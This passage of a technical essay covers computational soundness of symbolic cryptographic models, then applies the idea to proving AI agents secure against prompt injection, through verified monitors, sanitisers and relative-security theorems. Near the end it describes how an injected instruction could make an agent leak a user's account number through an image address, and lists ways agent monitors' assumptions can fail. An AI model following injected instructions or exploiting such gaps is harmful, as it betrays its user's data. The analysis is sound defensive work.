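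The theorem doesn't cover the attack on Example 1 of the 1983 paper, because the attacker, Z, has to send a message to B. To cover that attack, the theorem had to be extended to attackers who take part in the protocol.

### Attackers who send messages

Herzog turned the central assumption of the Dolev-Yao model, that the attacker can produce only messages in the closure C[S], into a property that a real encryption scheme may or may not have. First, every symbolic message gets an encoding as a bit string with a label such as "nonce", "pair" or "enc". A scheme then has weak Dolev-Yao non-malleability if, for every efficient attacker, every finite S without key cycles and every M outside C[S],

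Pr[the attacker, given S, outputs an encoding of M] is negligible.

Semantic security doesn't stop an attacker from changing a ciphertext in ways that no closure rule permits. An ElGamal ciphertext for a message m consists of two numbers, g^r and m·y^r, where y is the public key and r is random. Anyone can multiply the second number by 4 to get a valid encryption of 4m. An attacker could therefore turn an encrypted bid of 100 into an encrypted bid of 400 without learning either figure.

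Chosen-ciphertext security does rule it out. The game is the same as for semantic security, except that the attacker may also ask the tester to decrypt any ciphertext other than the one it has to identify. ElGamal fails this test because the attacker can multiply the encrypted message by 4, ask for the result to be decrypted, and divide the answer by 4.

Herzog and colleagues first derived non-malleability from a property called plaintext awareness. That property relied on a random oracle, an imaginary public function that gives a random output for each new input. Herzog's thesis showed that chosen-ciphertext security is enough. Donnelly, in *Soundness of the Formal Model for Active Adversaries*, gives a compact proof and corrects several errors in the published version.

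The simplest case shows how the proof works. In Example 2 of the 1983 paper, the protocol is safe because Z can't replace A's name inside an encrypted message with its own. Suppose some efficient attacker could do this and turn enc(K_B, pair(A, N)) into enc(K_B, pair(Z, N)), where N is a secret nonce of η bits. The proof uses this attacker to win the chosen-ciphertext game:

1. A program picks N and submits two messages to the tester. One is pair(A, N), and the other is a string of zeros of the same length.
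2. The tester encrypts one of them, and the program passes the result to the attacker.
3. The attacker returns a new ciphertext. The program asks the tester to decrypt it, which the rules allow because it isn't the original.
4. If the tester encrypted pair(A, N), the attacker succeeds with the assumed probability and N appears in the answer. If the tester encrypted zeros, the attacker has seen nothing that depends on N and can include it only by luck, with a probability of about 2^−η.
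5. The program therefore guesses "pair(A, N)" whenever it sees N, and does noticeably better than chance. This contradicts chosen-ciphertext security.

If a general M is outside the closure, at least one of its parts is too, because otherwise the attacker could have built M by the rules. The program follows such parts down until it reaches a nonce or a private key that the attacker shouldn't have. If S contains many ciphertexts, the proof replaces them with zeros one at a time. An attacker who detects the n replacements as a whole with advantage δ must detect at least one of them with advantage at least δ/n. So if the attacker's advantage is at most 2⁻⁶⁰ for a single ciphertext, it is at most about 2⁻⁴⁰ for a million.

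The absence of key cycles matters in this proof because the program doesn't have the private key for the tester's public key and therefore can't prepare a message that contains it.

Herzog's property concerns a single message that the attacker derives from a given set. In *Soundness of Formal Encryption in the Presence of Active Adversaries*, Micciancio and Warinschi proved a theorem about whole runs. With probability 1 − ε, where ε is negligible, a run of the real protocol against an efficient attacker corresponds to a run of the symbolic one. So if no symbolic run reaches a bad state, a real attacker can reach one with probability at most ε. The theorem covers protocols in which two users take turns, encrypt only with each other's public keys, create no new keys, and stop as soon as a message looks wrong.

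Lowe's corrected Needham-Schroeder protocol is an example of why the condition on the encryption matters. Adão, Bana and colleagues report in *Soundness and Completeness of Formal Encryption* that other researchers proved this protocol secure in the computational model, but also found that semantic security alone is not enough for it. Lowe's symbolic proof is therefore a reliable guide only for implementations with stronger encryption.

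### Key cycles and message lengths

A key cycle occurs when a key encrypts itself, either directly or through other keys, as in pair(enc(K₁, K₂), enc(K₂, K₁)). This can happen by accident if someone encrypts a backup of a disk with a key stored on that disk. In the symbolic model, an attacker who has neither K₁ nor K₂ learns nothing from this pair.

Real encryption can fail when a key is encrypted under itself, even if the scheme meets the standard security definition. Suppose a secure scheme is changed so that it sends the message unencrypted whenever the message is its own secret key. An attacker in the security game can't exploit the change, because it would need to know the key already to submit it as a message. But enc(K, K) now reveals K to anyone who sees it.

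Adão and colleagues restored soundness with a newer requirement, key-dependent-message security, under which ciphertexts must stay unreadable even if the messages depend on the keys. This requirement neither implies nor follows from the property that Abadi and Rogaway had used. The symbolic model had relied on a guarantee that the usual definitions of the time didn't provide.

Message length caused a different problem. Encryptions of the word "yes" and of a whole novel both have the pattern □, but anyone can tell them apart by size. Abadi and Rogaway's theorem assumes a scheme that hides length, which is practical only in very limited settings. The solution here was to give the symbolic attacker more information. Donnelly's version labels each box with the structure of the message inside and assumes that messages with the same structure have the same length. Adão and colleagues worked out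 more generally how to weaken the symbolic model to match whatever a given scheme leaks.

### Exclusive-or and hash functions

In the usual symbolic models, an attacker who sees the exclusive-or of two long English texts but knows neither text can't recover them. In practice a codebreaker often can, because English is predictable. Backes and Pfitzmann (2009), in *Limits of the BRSIM/UC Soundness of Dolev-Yao-style XOR*, concluded that a sound model must let the attacker separate the two parts unless at least one is random. They proved that a model with this change is sound against eavesdroppers, but that no comparably general result is possible for active attackers under their definition of soundness.

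Random strings don't avoid the problem entirely. Suppose a server publishes 201 random 128-bit strings and offers a prize to anyone who can choose some of the first 200 so that their exclusive-or equals the last. Nobody can win in the symbolic model, because it assumes that independent nonces never satisfy such an equation. In a real system, the first 200 strings can almost certainly be combined to give any 128-bit string, and a computer can find a winning selection almost instantly by solving linear equations.

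In *The impossibility of computationally sound XOR* (2010), Unruh used a simple example to prove that no symbolic theory of exclusive-or is computationally sound. But according to *Verifying Cryptographic Security Implementations in C Using Automated Model Extraction* (2020), Küsters and Truderung obtained a soundness theorem for a limited class of protocols.

Hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a short fingerprint, also cause trouble. Symbolic models assume that a fingerprint reveals nothing except to someone who guesses the message and compares. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008), in *Limits of the BRSIM/UC Soundness of Dolev-Yao Models with Hashes*, showed that this assumption isn't sound in general under a strong definition. The definition requires a simulator, a program that connects the real attacker to the symbolic system so convincingly that honest users can't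 tell it from the real one. In one of their counterexamples:

1. An honest user picks a random message m and tells it to the attacker privately, outside the system.
2. The user sends the hash of m through the system.
3. The attacker computes the hash of m itself, compares the two, and tells the user whether they match.

In the real system, the hash the attacker sees always matches the hash of m. In the symbolic system, the simulator has to give the attacker a hash without having seen m, so it can only guess, and the user notices the difference.

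Backes and colleagues found that the symbolic model is sound if the hash function is a random oracle, or if users hash only single nonces. Banning users from hashing ordinary messages such as emails isn't enough, because they can build large expressions that serve the same purpose. Backes and colleagues argued that adding randomness to the hash wouldn't by itself solve the problem. But *New look at impossibility result on Dolev-Yao models with hashes* (Vajda, 2011) proposed a randomised hash that allows a sound implementation without a random oracle.

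Symbolic analysis of such protocols can still be useful despite these results about exclusive-or and hashes. Backes and his co-authors used a demanding definition, under which the real system must be able to replace the symbolic one in any surrounding protocol, and they left open whether weaker guarantees are possible. Even without a soundness theorem, a symbolic proof rules out attacks that use only the operations the model allows, and *Verifying Cryptographic Security Implementations in C Using Automated Model Extraction* recommends it as an initial check.

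### Algorithms that ignore how numbers are written

The generic group model also restricts the algorithms an attacker may use. In the discrete logarithm problem, the attacker is given g and h = g^x in a group of prime order p and has to find x. ElGamal would be insecure if this were easy. In the model, the attacker sees only meaningless labels for the group's elements. It can multiply or divide two elements and check whether two labels are the same. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) describes such algorithms as having no access to the group's representation.

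This makes it possible to prove a lower bound without any unproven assumption:

1. Every element the attacker can build has the form g^(a + bx), where the attacker knows a and b.
2. Two different expressions a + bx and a′ + b′x are equal, modulo p, for at most one of the p possible values of x.
3. After q operations the attacker has at most about q²/2 pairs to compare, so the probability that any two coincide is at most about q²/(2p). Until two coincide, the labels reveal essentially nothing about x.

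For a group with about 2²⁵⁶ elements, 2¹⁰⁰ operations give the attacker a chance of about 2⁻⁵⁷. A good chance takes about 2¹²⁸ operations.

The bound fails for numbers modulo a 256-bit prime, because the attacker can factor the numbers as well as multiply and compare them. To see how factoring helps, suppose the prime is 101 and the attacker wants the x for which 2^x leaves the remainder 17 when divided by 101.

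- 2⁷ = 128 leaves the remainder 27, which is 3³. If 3 corresponds to the exponent y, then 3y = 7, up to multiples of 100. This gives y = 69, because 3 × 69 = 207.
- 17 × 2⁸ leaves the remainder 9, which is 3². So x + 8 = 2 × 69 = 138, again up to multiples of 100, and x = 30.

The method, index calculus, does the same with many small primes at once, and for a 256-bit prime it needs far fewer than 2¹²⁸ steps. The theorem is still true, but it covers only generic algorithms, and index calculus isn't one. For well-chosen elliptic curves, nobody has published a comparable way to exploit the representation, so the generic bound remains a useful guide to key lengths there.

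The same proof is therefore informative for one group and misleading for another, and a designer must know the particular group to tell which. An analysis that treats a language model as a black box can mislead in a similar way if the attacker can download the model's parameters.

### Listing what the attacker cannot do

Gergei Bana and Hubert Comon-Lundh reversed the usual method in papers from 2012 and 2014. In their approach, whatever the attacker sends is f(everything seen so far), where f can be any efficient function. The analyst then writes axioms about what no such function can do. Two typical axioms, in simplified form, use ~ for "no efficient algorithm can tell these apart":

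- enc(K, m₀) ~ enc(K, m₁), if the two messages have the same length, the encryption uses fresh randomness, and the matching private key appears nowhere else.
- n ⊕ t ~ n′, if n and n′ are fresh nonces of the same length as t, and n appears nowhere else.

A security proof derives the desired property from such axioms, so an analyst who forgets one may fail to prove a true claim but won't prove a false one. In the Dolev-Yao model, an analyst who forgets something the attacker can do may "prove" a false claim, as in the case of the dishonest shop. With axioms, the remaining danger is that one is false for the scheme in use, so cryptographers justify each one by a reduction.

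The conditions in these axioms also prevent the earlier failures. The first axiom excludes key cycles and messages of different lengths. The second axiom applies only if one part of the exclusive-or is random, and it doesn't imply that the attacker can do nothing else with exclusive-or, so Unruh's result is not an obstacle.

In Squirrel, a prover based on this approach, the user guides each proof and the program checks the steps. According to Barthe, researchers have applied Squirrel to a representative set of cryptographic building blocks, and it also supports proofs against attackers with quantum computers. Squirrel requires more human work than a tool like Tamarin, which can often find a proof or an attack by itself.

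### What could replace the hardness assumption?

A soundness theorem for an AI agent could take the same form as Micciancio and Warinschi's. Its symbolic side would briefly describe what the agent may do with untrusted content. The theorem would state that, against any attacker with a given budget, the agent with its real language model stays within this description except with probability ε. In cryptography, ε is small because a successful attacker could solve a problem that experts believe is hard. The agent's theorem would need a similar reason to expect a small ε, but the known hardness results about learned models mostly concern artificial tasks or limit what the defender can do.

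**A verified monitor** avoids the question for tool calls, because ε is zero if every call passes through the monitor and its code is correct. Engineers know how to prove properties of such code. Barthe's examples include machine-checked proofs that the seL4 operating system kernel confines each program's authority, and a formalization of Cedar, an access-rule language that Amazon Web Services uses, in the proof assistant Lean.

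Dongol also proves a theorem that resembles computational soundness. Let δ(σ) be the part of the secret data σ that an agent is supposed to reveal. For Alice's meeting assistant, this is her calendar. The reference agent, which never obeys untrusted content, discloses at most δ if any two of its runs with the same attacker input and the same δ(σ) look the same to the attacker. The theorem states that if the reference agent discloses at most δ and the real agent is relatively secure, then the real agent also discloses at most δ. An analyst can therefore check the bound on the plan alone, without considering prompt injection, and then apply it to the agent that is exposed to prompt injection. This is probably the closest that agents have to a soundness theorem. However, both agents in the theorem are mathematical models, and the theorem limits what an attacker can learn but doesn't ensure that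 the agent's summaries are true.

Certified robustness is a claim about the learned component. Like Bana and Comon-Lundh's axioms, a certificate describes something the attacker can't do, and it holds however much computing power the attacker has. But it covers only changes to an original input, so it doesn't cover an email that a stranger wrote from scratch. The certificate could still be a useful step in a proof about a system whose other parts restrict the input.

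**A trusted sanitiser** is a program σ that rewrites untrusted content before the model reads it. Dongol's condition is

parse(σ(v)) = nothing, for every item of content v,

so the model never treats sanitised text as an instruction. If this holds, the agent takes exactly the same steps as the reference agent, and it is relatively secure with any plan and any monitor, even against an attacker who can measure timing. This is much more than the fence theorem gives, and no tool has to be withdrawn. But the condition depends on the model as well as the sanitiser. A model that treats every text as an instruction would defeat any sanitiser, so the unproven assumption about the model has only moved.

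One way to meet the condition is to let through only values of a fixed form, as CaMeL's quarantined model can. If there are few enough possible inputs, a developer could test the condition on all of them, for a fixed request and a model that makes no random choices. For example, the shopping agent that receives only two scores per review has 121 possible pairs of scores for each review, so three reviews give 121³ = 1,771,561 possible inputs, which a computer could try in full.

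Free text would need something like a hardness assumption. Suppose that, for each item the attacker writes, the model follows instructions in the sanitised text with probability at most ε, whatever happened before. Then the agent behaves like the reference agent throughout n items with probability at least 1 − nε. This has the form of a soundness theorem and takes one line to prove, but it is hard to find a reason to believe that ε is small for the worst text an attacker could write.

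Hardness assumptions are also unproven, and HAWK's designers turned out to be wrong about theirs. But cryptographers can study the same short mathematical problem for decades and choose longer keys if they want more safety. An assumption about free text would concern one sanitiser and one version of one model, and developers would have to test it again after every update. The evidence for it is also much weaker, since even in favourable tests, attacks on the best models have succeeded about once in a thousand attempts, which is far from negligible. At that rate, the bound allows up to a 5% chance that the agent goes wrong after 50 malicious emails.

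### From the proof to the running agent

A perfect theorem about a model and its monitor would still be a theorem about a description of them. Dongol's proofs apply to a deployed agent only if it meets the seven assumptions about the software around the model. The table gives an example of how each could fail:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Trusted execution | The model can skip a step or rewrite the plan |
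| Complete mediation | The agent has a browser that the monitor doesn't control |
| Mediated reads | The host program puts a page into the model's context first and informs the monitor afterwards |
| Silent denials | A refusal appears in a public log |
| Limited observation | Showing Alice a reply loads an image from the attacker's server |
| Fresh sessions | A memory feature brings old text back |
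| Trusted channels | Strangers can add events to the calendar |

Dongol notes that a program that checks and then executes every call and every fetch, as AgentDojo's does, satisfies the assumptions of complete mediation and mediated reads. If the model issues several calls at once, the program must put them in some order before the monitor decides on them. The assumptions about what the attacker can see are harder to check, because they also depend on logs, error messages and the software that displays replies.

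Suppose a developer updates the chat window so that it shows images. An injected instruction could make the model end its summary with an image address containing Alice's account number, and the window would send the number to the attacker's server when it fetched the image. The plan, the monitor and the machine-checked proof would be unchanged, but the proof would no longer apply. An ordinary product update can break one of these assumptions without anyone noticing, whereas breaking an encryption scheme usually takes a new mathematical idea.

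The model also leaves out some common tools. In Dongol's definitions, a tool call returns only whether the monitor allowed it, and untrusted content arrives through separate reads. This excludes a search engine that the attacker runs, because the attacker could read private data in the query and then choose the reply. An agent with such a tool can satisfy all seven assumptions and still not be covered by the theorems.

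Cryptographers have narrowed a similar gap between protocols and programs. The method in *Verifying Cryptographic Security Implementations in C Using Automated Model Extraction* derives a symbolic model from a program's C code, checks it with ProVerif, and uses a soundness theorem to carry the result over to the computational model. The user still has to trust a hand-written template and some supporting functions. The author also cautions that soundness theorems cover few cryptographic operations and often depend on assumptions that real software doesn't enforce.

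Barthe points out that even when the source code is correct, an ordinary compiler can undo its protection against timing attacks by adding a branch that depends on a secret. Researchers have proved that some compilers preserve this protection, and a monitor meant to resist an attacker who can measure time would need to be compiled with one of these.

A tool that extracted a model like Dongol's from an agent's code could probably check complete mediation automatically. Checking that sessions are fresh would be harder if the language model runs on another company's servers, where the agent's developer can't see what the service stores.
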